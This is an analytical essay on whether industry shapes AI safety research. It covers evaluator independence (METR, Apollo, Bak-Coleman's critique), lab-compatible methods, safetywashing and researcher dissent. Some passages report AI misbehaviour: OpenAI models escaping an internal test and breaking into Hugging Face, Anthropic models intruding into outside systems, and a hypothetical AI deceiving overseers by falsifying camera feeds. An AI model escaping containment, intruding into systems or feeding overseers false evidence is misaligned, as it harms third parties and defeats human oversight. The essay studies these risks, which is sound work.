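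The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 2,959 contained only ethics keywords ("pure ethics"), and just 609 contained both ("mixed").

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

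The divide is real, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration would exist in any network with the same shape. They also classed 51% of the authors they mapped as mixed because their papers used keywords from both fields, so many researchers apparently take an interest in both subjects even if they seldom work with people from the other side.

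How AI safety is defined affects whether companies seem to have narrowed the field. If it includes only work that the AI safety community recognises, it will seem to neglect bias and other everyday harms, but if it also includes AI ethics, about half of the conference papers deal with these subjects. Companies have reason to welcome some ethics research, though. A method that makes a model treat users more fairly also improves the product, while a finding that nobody should use AI to screen job applicants would reduce sales.

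### What experts say the priorities should be

In May 2026, researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report, including staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who took part as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. The previous year's report had only the first three. The 2026 report added resilience because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

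Several of the under-studied subjects now appear among the priorities:

- **Mental health:** Researchers should run real-world trials of how AI affects users, with companies releasing products gradually, as happens with new medicines.
- **Sycophancy:** Developers need better ways to measure and prevent models from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs.
- **Interacting agents:** Testers should attack groups of AI agents working together, and monitors should watch for coordinated misuse after release.
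- **Harms after release:** Organisations need clear procedures for reporting incidents, and researchers should track how often abuse such as fake sexual images occurs.

The priorities for mental health and consumer protection also don't mention the loss of skills. None of the four main areas covers whether to build more capable systems or how to limit them, although the report describes itself as a statement of technical research priorities, not a policy document. Because company staff helped write the report, it can't serve as the independent baseline needed to show whether companies have distorted the field. But their involvement suggests that people at the companies can support research on harms from their own products.

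Paper counts can be misleading, because a small number of new papers on a problem might mean that researchers have already done most of their part. On child sexual abuse material, for example, Casper and Mindermann say that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards.

### Is there a tilt?

The answer depends on which institutions companies are compared with. Companies focus more than the six universities on alignment and accuracy, and less on bias, medicine and misinformation. The difference is modest where Strauss and colleagues give figures, and the comparison leaves out non-profits, government institutes and every university outside the United States.

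The stronger evidence concerns technical research as a whole. Arb Research estimates that most technical researchers work on lab-compatible methods, whoever employs or funds them. The mix of projects at MATS, a fellowship programme, is similar. This mix is skewed if a large share of technical work should study AI's effects on its users. None of these studies establishes what that share should be, and none counts research on limits to AI development well enough to show how rare it is.

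The counts also don't establish the cause, because they would look much the same whichever of the proposed explanations was right. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives together with a philosophy that puts the risk of human extinction first. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes, including legal requirements, the ease of measuring some harms, and industry's capture of academic research, but acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

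## How independent are the organisations that test AI models from outside?

The comparison with bank regulators fits outside evaluators better than it fits most AI safety researchers. Outside evaluators test a company's models or review its safety claims. Both evaluators and bank regulators have to judge firms that have far more staff and information than they do, and both rely on those firms for much of what they see.

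### What evaluators do

The non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results in June 2026. It also reviews the reports companies write to argue that their models are safe. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes.

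Companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for outside testing. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that companies run new models internally without necessarily doing much safety testing first. In one internal test, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off, and its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The day before the briefing, Chan had published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Working with company staff evidently did not stop him from criticising their employers.

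Evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on things that can't be learned from a finished model, such as whether the company monitors everything the model does internally.

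The proposed remedy is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Several frontier companies committed to the idea in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the six-person team has company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

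OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors good choices but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on how embedding should work. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The letter has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on bias in AI.

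In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several evaluators with different expertise and give them the same access as senior staff who do similar work. The Forum also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited review, in which the company may remove material only for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Evaluators should also be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

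The letter's demand for "meaningfully independent" evaluators means, at a minimum, that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator must also keep editorial control, and disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest.

These rules mainly address material capture. The ban on other business could affect Accenture, a large consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. But the specific minimum terms would allow evaluation by a non-profit whose donors own shares in an AI company and whose staff used to work there. The general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts might cover those ties, depending on how strictly evaluators interpret it.

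### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, thinks these omitted ties are the main problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traces links among AI companies, effective altruist charities and the Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three.

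One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. According to Guidelight's biography of Hedley, which Bak-Coleman quotes, Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the funders of AI safety. Hedley also worked at a Georgetown research centre and co-founded a forecasting institute, both of which Bak-Coleman describes as funded by effective altruists. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The Forum's letter lists Dattani as co-founder of a company that insures AI risks.

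Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on how a reasonable outsider would see the arrangement, and he doesn't accuse anyone of changing a finding to please a company. He takes his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to write down the full details of any conflict, then ask whether an unaffiliated person who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to apply the test to an imaginary case in which the companies are BP and Shell and the charity is called "Carboniferous Giving". He expects the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but says this would leave the overall structure in place.

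The oil comparison is a strong argument that the public has reason to be wary, but it is less useful for judging what evaluators believe. Many of the links on Bak-Coleman's map run between charities and evaluators, so they could just as easily have spread the outlook of effective altruism as that of AI companies. And in a field this small, a map of who has worked with whom would show many links even if nobody had influenced anyone.

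Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation that the Forum published in December 2025. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or are considering an offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. That is a sensible period, given how slowly SEC accountants' leniency towards their former firms faded.

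Bak-Coleman gives several cases in which these gaps mattered:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
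- Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

The job talks are the clearest conflict, because they gave the evaluator a personal reason to please Anthropic. But METR disclosed them itself, in the section Bak-Coleman cites, although the checklist would not have required it to. The evaluator still took part in the assessment. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds in it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

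### METR's money and friends

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models for research, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges, who concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, estimates that this use is worth millions of dollars. Evaluators need to use the models to test them, so free access is partly a condition of the work. It also saves METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and a company could withdraw the access.

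METR has also had funding ties to Coefficient Giving. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded under its earlier name. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

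METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. We can't tell from these ties how METR behaves when it disagrees with Anthropic.

### How METR has judged Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The company argued, among other things, that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a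 catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

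For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that embedded staff have since received. The terms allowed Anthropic to block the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments led to minor changes but did not alter the review's conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR said the sample was too small and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

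By November METR had much more information but could share less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they did in October, so METR's independence matters more as its access improves.

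METR still used that access to challenge the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even preparing for a review can turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and found three. While assembling records for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

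METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while the company could block publication, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. But in all three reviews METR agreed that the risk was low, so none of them gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. We don't yet know what METR would write, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

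METR may have been right to agree. The July models' limited capability was a good reason to think they could not cause a catastrophe, and evaluators can test capability themselves. That reason will become weaker as models improve, so later reviews will be better evidence of how independent the evaluators are.

### Who chooses the questions?

An evaluator can judge a company's answers harshly and still accept its choice of questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It breaks the case on misalignment into eight main claims for a reviewer to check. The report's three subjects do not include dependence on chatbots or whether Anthropic should be building more capable models.

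METR has sometimes gone beyond checking a company's work and changed the question, although it has stayed within the company's general subject of how dangerous its models are. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic had considered AI that fully automates research but had overlooked the danger from AI that only speeds it up a great deal. METR made that acceleration the subject of its assessment in the autumn.

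Some proposals would give companies more say in what outside evaluators investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Companies would have to make definite claims, but they would also decide which claims to make. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies already have a major role in designing and marketing evaluations.

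METR and Anthropic may agree on the questions because METR took them from Anthropic, because both came out of the same community, or because the questions are the right ones. A reader can't tell which from the published reviews alone.

There are also no agreed methods for answering the questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much yet. A model might do well on a company's tests because it is safe, or because training has taught it to pass them. Unlike the SEC's accountants, an evaluator who is too generous about a model may never face a correction, or may face one only after a disaster.

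### Inspectors who stay on site

The New York Fed's supervisors were too deferential before the 2008 crisis even though they had legal powers, which makes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors less reassuring. The evaluators will see company staff just as often, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can send them away.

Bak-Coleman thinks the model for embedding comes from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. The commission has traditionally limited how long inspectors can stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. For many years, the maximum was seven years. The Forum's letter sets no such limit. Rotation would be difficult for METR, which Gyges says has about 35 employees, because each departure would remove someone who had spent months learning how a company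 works. A strong professional identity might offer some protection, as it seemed to among Dutch bank supervisors, but AI evaluation is a very new profession.

Governments may soon strengthen evaluators' position. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such state law. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

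If the law requires audits, a company can't avoid scrutiny by turning every evaluator away. Auditors would also have paying clients, so they would depend less on donors who own shares in AI companies. But if companies can choose their auditors, a strict one may lose next year's contract even if its fee didn't depend on its findings. Over time the more lenient firms would grow, as the company-funded scientists did in Holman and Bruner's model, even if no auditor changed its standards.

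An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the initial money. A shared fund would make it harder for one company to punish its own assessor, but assessors would still depend on the industry for their income.

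## Is the preference for lab-compatible methods a bias or a sound judgement?

Researchers who depend on AI companies for jobs, models or money may still have picked the right problems. Most technical safety research uses lab-compatible methods, and someone with no ties to these companies could defend that emphasis. Critics reply that the field has drifted towards work that is easy to do and easy for companies to accept.

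### Feedback from real models

An experiment on a real model can prove a researcher wrong within days. If she thinks a new training method will make a model more honest, she can train one copy with it and one without, then compare their answers. Researchers who prove theorems about an idealised superhuman agent have no such check, and may spend years describing a system that nobody ever builds.

Many people in the field think it relied on theory for too long. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One of the mistakes they mentioned most often was too much theoretical argument, and they were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' behaviour and governance research. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of theoretical work, was available to give the other side.

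Two of the experts thought researchers should concentrate on language models even if human-level AI turns out to work differently, because researchers can at least study the systems that exist. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, was more cautious, pointing out that people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. Language models have advanced a great deal since he said this, so experiments on them are more likely to stay relevant.

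A more serious difficulty is that researchers learn from an experiment only if they can see the result. Suppose an AI system guards a warehouse and the owners watch it through cameras. If a simple system fails, the owners will see a gap on a shelf. A much more capable system might feed the cameras a false picture, and owners who rewarded it for reassuring pictures would be training it to deceive them.

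The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this kind of tampering breaks the usual cycle of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Researchers can partly get around this by training a small model to tamper on purpose and testing whether a method detects it. The test is useful only if the staged tampering resembles what a capable system would do on its own.

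### What companies have, and what they will use

Some dangerous behaviour first appears in models that only company staff can study. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an outside researcher with a downloaded model could not have observed this. This is a good reason to work closely with companies but a weaker one to share their priorities. A researcher with full access to an unreleased model could use that access to show that the company should never release the model.

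Adoption matters too, because a safeguard reduces risk only if developers use it. Suppose one method removes 30% of a risk and every company will adopt it, while another removes 90% but has a 10% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are 30% and 9%, so a researcher who wants to prevent harm should work on the weaker method.

However, the chance of adoption can change. Laws, public pressure or a company's own staff could raise the stronger method's chance above one in three, the point at which it becomes the better choice in this example. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes such a change at OpenAI, which used to resist regulation but recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped bring this about, while a spokesperson credited what the company was seeing in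 its own technology.

Governments could also use safety research. For example, governments rather than companies would use a method for checking whether another country is secretly training a forbidden model. Whether AI companies like the method matters less if governments can make them comply.

### Short timelines

If dangerous systems are a few years away, a theory that needs twenty years of work will arrive too late. Some well-informed people think the danger is that close. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

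Someone who agrees with Christiano might work on improving the monitoring and training that companies already use, in the hope that these methods will keep the next few generations of AI trustworthy enough to help with the harder problems. Wentworth lists this hope among the common rationalisations for avoiding hard problems. But a convenient belief can still be correct, so calling it a rationalisation doesn't show that the plan will fail.

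Short timelines are a strong argument against slow theoretical research, but they don't favour lab-compatible methods over limits on development. Anyone who expects dangerous systems in three years and a way to control them in ten has an obvious reason to want development delayed by seven years.

### The streetlight argument

Wentworth's essay, which he calls a postmortem on the field, begins with the old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers do the same by working on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

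He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. As this repeats across the field, most people end up working on problems like Bob's, whether or not those problems matter more.

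Wentworth then applies the idea to companies. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, while Paul's, loosely interpreted, might allow it. Sam makes Paul's view official, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The names clearly allude to Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano. If something like this happened, it was a selection effect on ideas, and Christiano's recent warning suggests that it did not require him to be complacent.

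Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also turn away from hard problems. A researcher glimpses the real difficulty, doesn't know where to start, and goes back to something manageable. Friends treat the easier work as useful, so the researcher never has to ask whether it helps.

In the essay, Wentworth explains how a bias could arise, but he does not try to prove that one exists. He takes it as given that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and links to other posts for the arguments. He also concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. He puts most of the blame on recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks rarely attract people with enough technical knowledge. The companies are a special case in his account, so it only partly supports the charge of cognitive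 capture.

One later reviewer of the essay argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress extra work is likely to bring. If a problem is ten times as important but an extra researcher is a hundred times less likely to solve it, the less important problem is the better choice. The reviewer thinks Wentworth is mostly complaining that other researchers don't share his taste for physics-style theory, but agrees that people at the companies have real incentives to believe alignment is easy. Another reviewer praises the account of streetlighting but thinks people can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

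The joke is also an imperfect comparison because the drunk man knows he dropped his keys in the park, while nobody knows which safety problem will turn out to be decisive. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable to start with the problems that are easiest to study, and this becomes a mistake only if researchers never move on to others.

Experts who consider both importance and tractability seem to favour lab-compatible research. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research on both criteria. The most promising areas included tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and deception, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents. This is some evidence that researchers choose these subjects for more than convenience. But the list contained only technical research, so the results can't show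 how the experts would have ranked such research against the question of whether to build a system at all.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A further weakness of work on measurable problems is that it may not be measuring safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined each of dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on well-known safety tests.

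More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. For example, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

A test can track capability and still measure something useful. A hospital is safer with a model that makes fewer factual errors, whatever the reason for the improvement. But companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers add little by pursuing gains that come with capability. This problem doesn't affect all lab-compatible research. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so progress on that test requires deliberate work.

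The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes the related complaint that alignment work at the companies mostly solves the problem of "building a product that people will pay for". This description fits training on human preferences well, but not tests that might delay a release, although those are lab-compatible too.

### Safety research as a substitute for rules

Good safety research can also help companies resist regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company facing a proposed licensing law, for instance, can point to its large safety team and ask for time for its own methods to work. The researchers on that team need not have intended this or even known about it.

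The word "safety" is vague enough that a company can meet the definition it prefers and call its product safe. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as preventing harms such as discrimination in ordinary use, while California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could meet one definition and still cause the harms covered by the other.

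But governments need safety research to regulate. An inspector can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without a reliable way to test for them, and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will need methods that companies and evaluators have already developed. The same test can replace a rule or make one enforceable, depending on whether the law attaches consequences to the result. Yew and Judge's argument therefore gives researchers good reason to care about how companies use their work, but less reason to stop doing it.

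### Is concern about AI a corporate plot?

Some critics go further and suspect that companies promote fear of AI for their own benefit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to three versions of this theory: that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, that they want to distract people from present harms, or that they want rules that only a few large firms can meet. He calls all three "clearly false".

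Part of his case is historical. In 2013, when Dario Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he and Christiano made up the technical safety team, and he told an interviewer he hoped AI developers could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of companies might avert an arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

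Alexander also argues that experts outside the large companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. If the worry were a corporate plot, it would be strange for Hinton and Bengio, who have no company to promote, to share it while LeCun does not.

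Alexander's broadest evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, which covered people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that over half of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

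The organisers' checks suggest that the result isn't explained by worried people being more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2023 round, which used very similar methods. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to respond. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group.

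The 2023 round also allows a rough check of Alexander's comparison between insiders and outsiders. The median risk estimate was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. This is good evidence that serious concern extends beyond company staff, though it doesn't show that the two groups were equally worried.

The survey and the history are strong evidence that the concern is sincere and widespread. They do little to settle whether the field has suffered cognitive capture, because captured people are sincere too. Turner's staff at the FSA believed what they told him about lending. Amodei plainly feared AI before he had a company to run, but running one could still have changed his views on how to respond. He worried about an arms race in 2017 and now leads one of the main competitors, although he has also called for developers to coordinate on slowing down.

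The survey is also weak evidence about methods. The 72% who wanted more safety research could have been thinking of interpretability, limits on development, or nothing specific. Many may not have known enough to choose between methods. In a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

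*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent and more relevant survey, in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The counts of the field can't show how much research there is on how to arrange and enforce a slowdown. One might expect a lot, given this support, but supporters may think the main obstacle is political and that more research would not help.

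### Dissent inside the companies

*What just happened?*, a retrospective on the AI safety community, accuses the community's pragmatic wing of being emotionally and strategically committed to almost never calling out people who misused arguments about how to make advanced AI go well. It says the clearest sign is the community's lack of criticism of AI companies "until recently". That reluctance weakened considerably in 2026, when some of the loudest critics were employees of those companies.

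On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers often sounded calmer in the press than in private. He also warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

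Several colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Other researchers told NPR that the leading companies were racing ahead while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). In July, demonstrators had marched through San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race".

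These protests are good evidence that working at an AI company doesn't reliably make people complacent. Some protesters also gave up or risked money, which makes them more credible. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million.

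We know less about the people who stayed silent. Curi points out that the best researchers are so scarce, and some so highly paid, that they have enormous leverage over their employers. A student hoping for a first job has no such leverage. OpenAI fired three employees around the beginning of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the firings were ordinary discipline, but they may still have made others more careful about what they say.

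The protests were also mainly about speed and regulation. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he wasn't judging safety research as a safety researcher. Nanda's example is more informative because it shows that a person can think AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone and still spend each working day on a lab-compatible method. If many researchers are like this, the field hasn't absorbed a comforting view of the danger from the companies, though it may have absorbed a narrower belief about which responses to that danger are realistic.

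### When AI does the research

AI systems have begun to do safety research, and so far they have succeeded on problems that people can measure. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which reports a study at Anthropic in which AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

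These experiments support part of the case for lab-compatible work. People who study measurable problems have long hoped that early AI systems would help solve later problems, and here AI agents did useful alignment research. The results also show the value of defining a problem precisely, because agents can then try many solutions and keep those that work. But the experiments used small models and failures that people already understood. A method that stops a small model from deceiving people on a test might only teach a more capable model to recognise the test.

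AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

If agents can improve scores but are poor judges of which problems matter, automation could narrow the research agenda without anyone deciding to. Suppose half of a field's researchers work on problems with a clear score, half work on problems without one, and each produces the same amount of work. If agents make the first group ten times as productive and don't help the second, scored problems go from 50% of the field's output to 91%. A newcomer reading the latest papers would see rapid progress in one kind of research and very little in the other.

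Companies would probably have the most influence over this work, because they have the most capable agents and the computers to run them. They could direct the agents towards neglected subjects, but commercial pressure would favour research on failures that annoy customers or delay releases.

Automation could also push people away from measurable problems. If an agent can reduce sycophancy more cheaply than a person can, the person would do more good by working on something agents can't yet do, such as finding a failure that nobody has defined. The employers that MATS interviewed already expect people with new ideas to become more valuable for this reason. So the Anthropic study strengthens the case for using computing power on measurable problems but weakens the case for building a career on them. Whether researchers switch to the slower work depends on whether anyone funds it.

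### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that today's lab-compatible research does some good, that companies have incentives to prefer it, and that most researchers sincerely fear the outcome they are trying to prevent. Much of their remaining disagreement is about facts.

Those who see the preference as a bias and those who see it as sound judgement differ over how closely the failures of present models resemble those of future ones. If deception in a dangerous system looks like deception in today's models, only more skilful, then years of experiments will have prepared people for it. But if a capable system can corrupt the evidence that researchers rely on, a long run of good results could be falsely reassuring. Checking whether safety methods keep working on later models will help to settle the disagreement, but it can't cover systems that don't exist yet.

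They also differ over whether more work on the neglected problems would lead to progress. Wentworth says that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to approach them at once. His critics can point out that gifted people worked on theory for years without producing methods that developers could use. If Wentworth is right, the field has turned away people and ideas that could have made a difference. Otherwise, Alice was right to give up, and Bob's small results are the best available.

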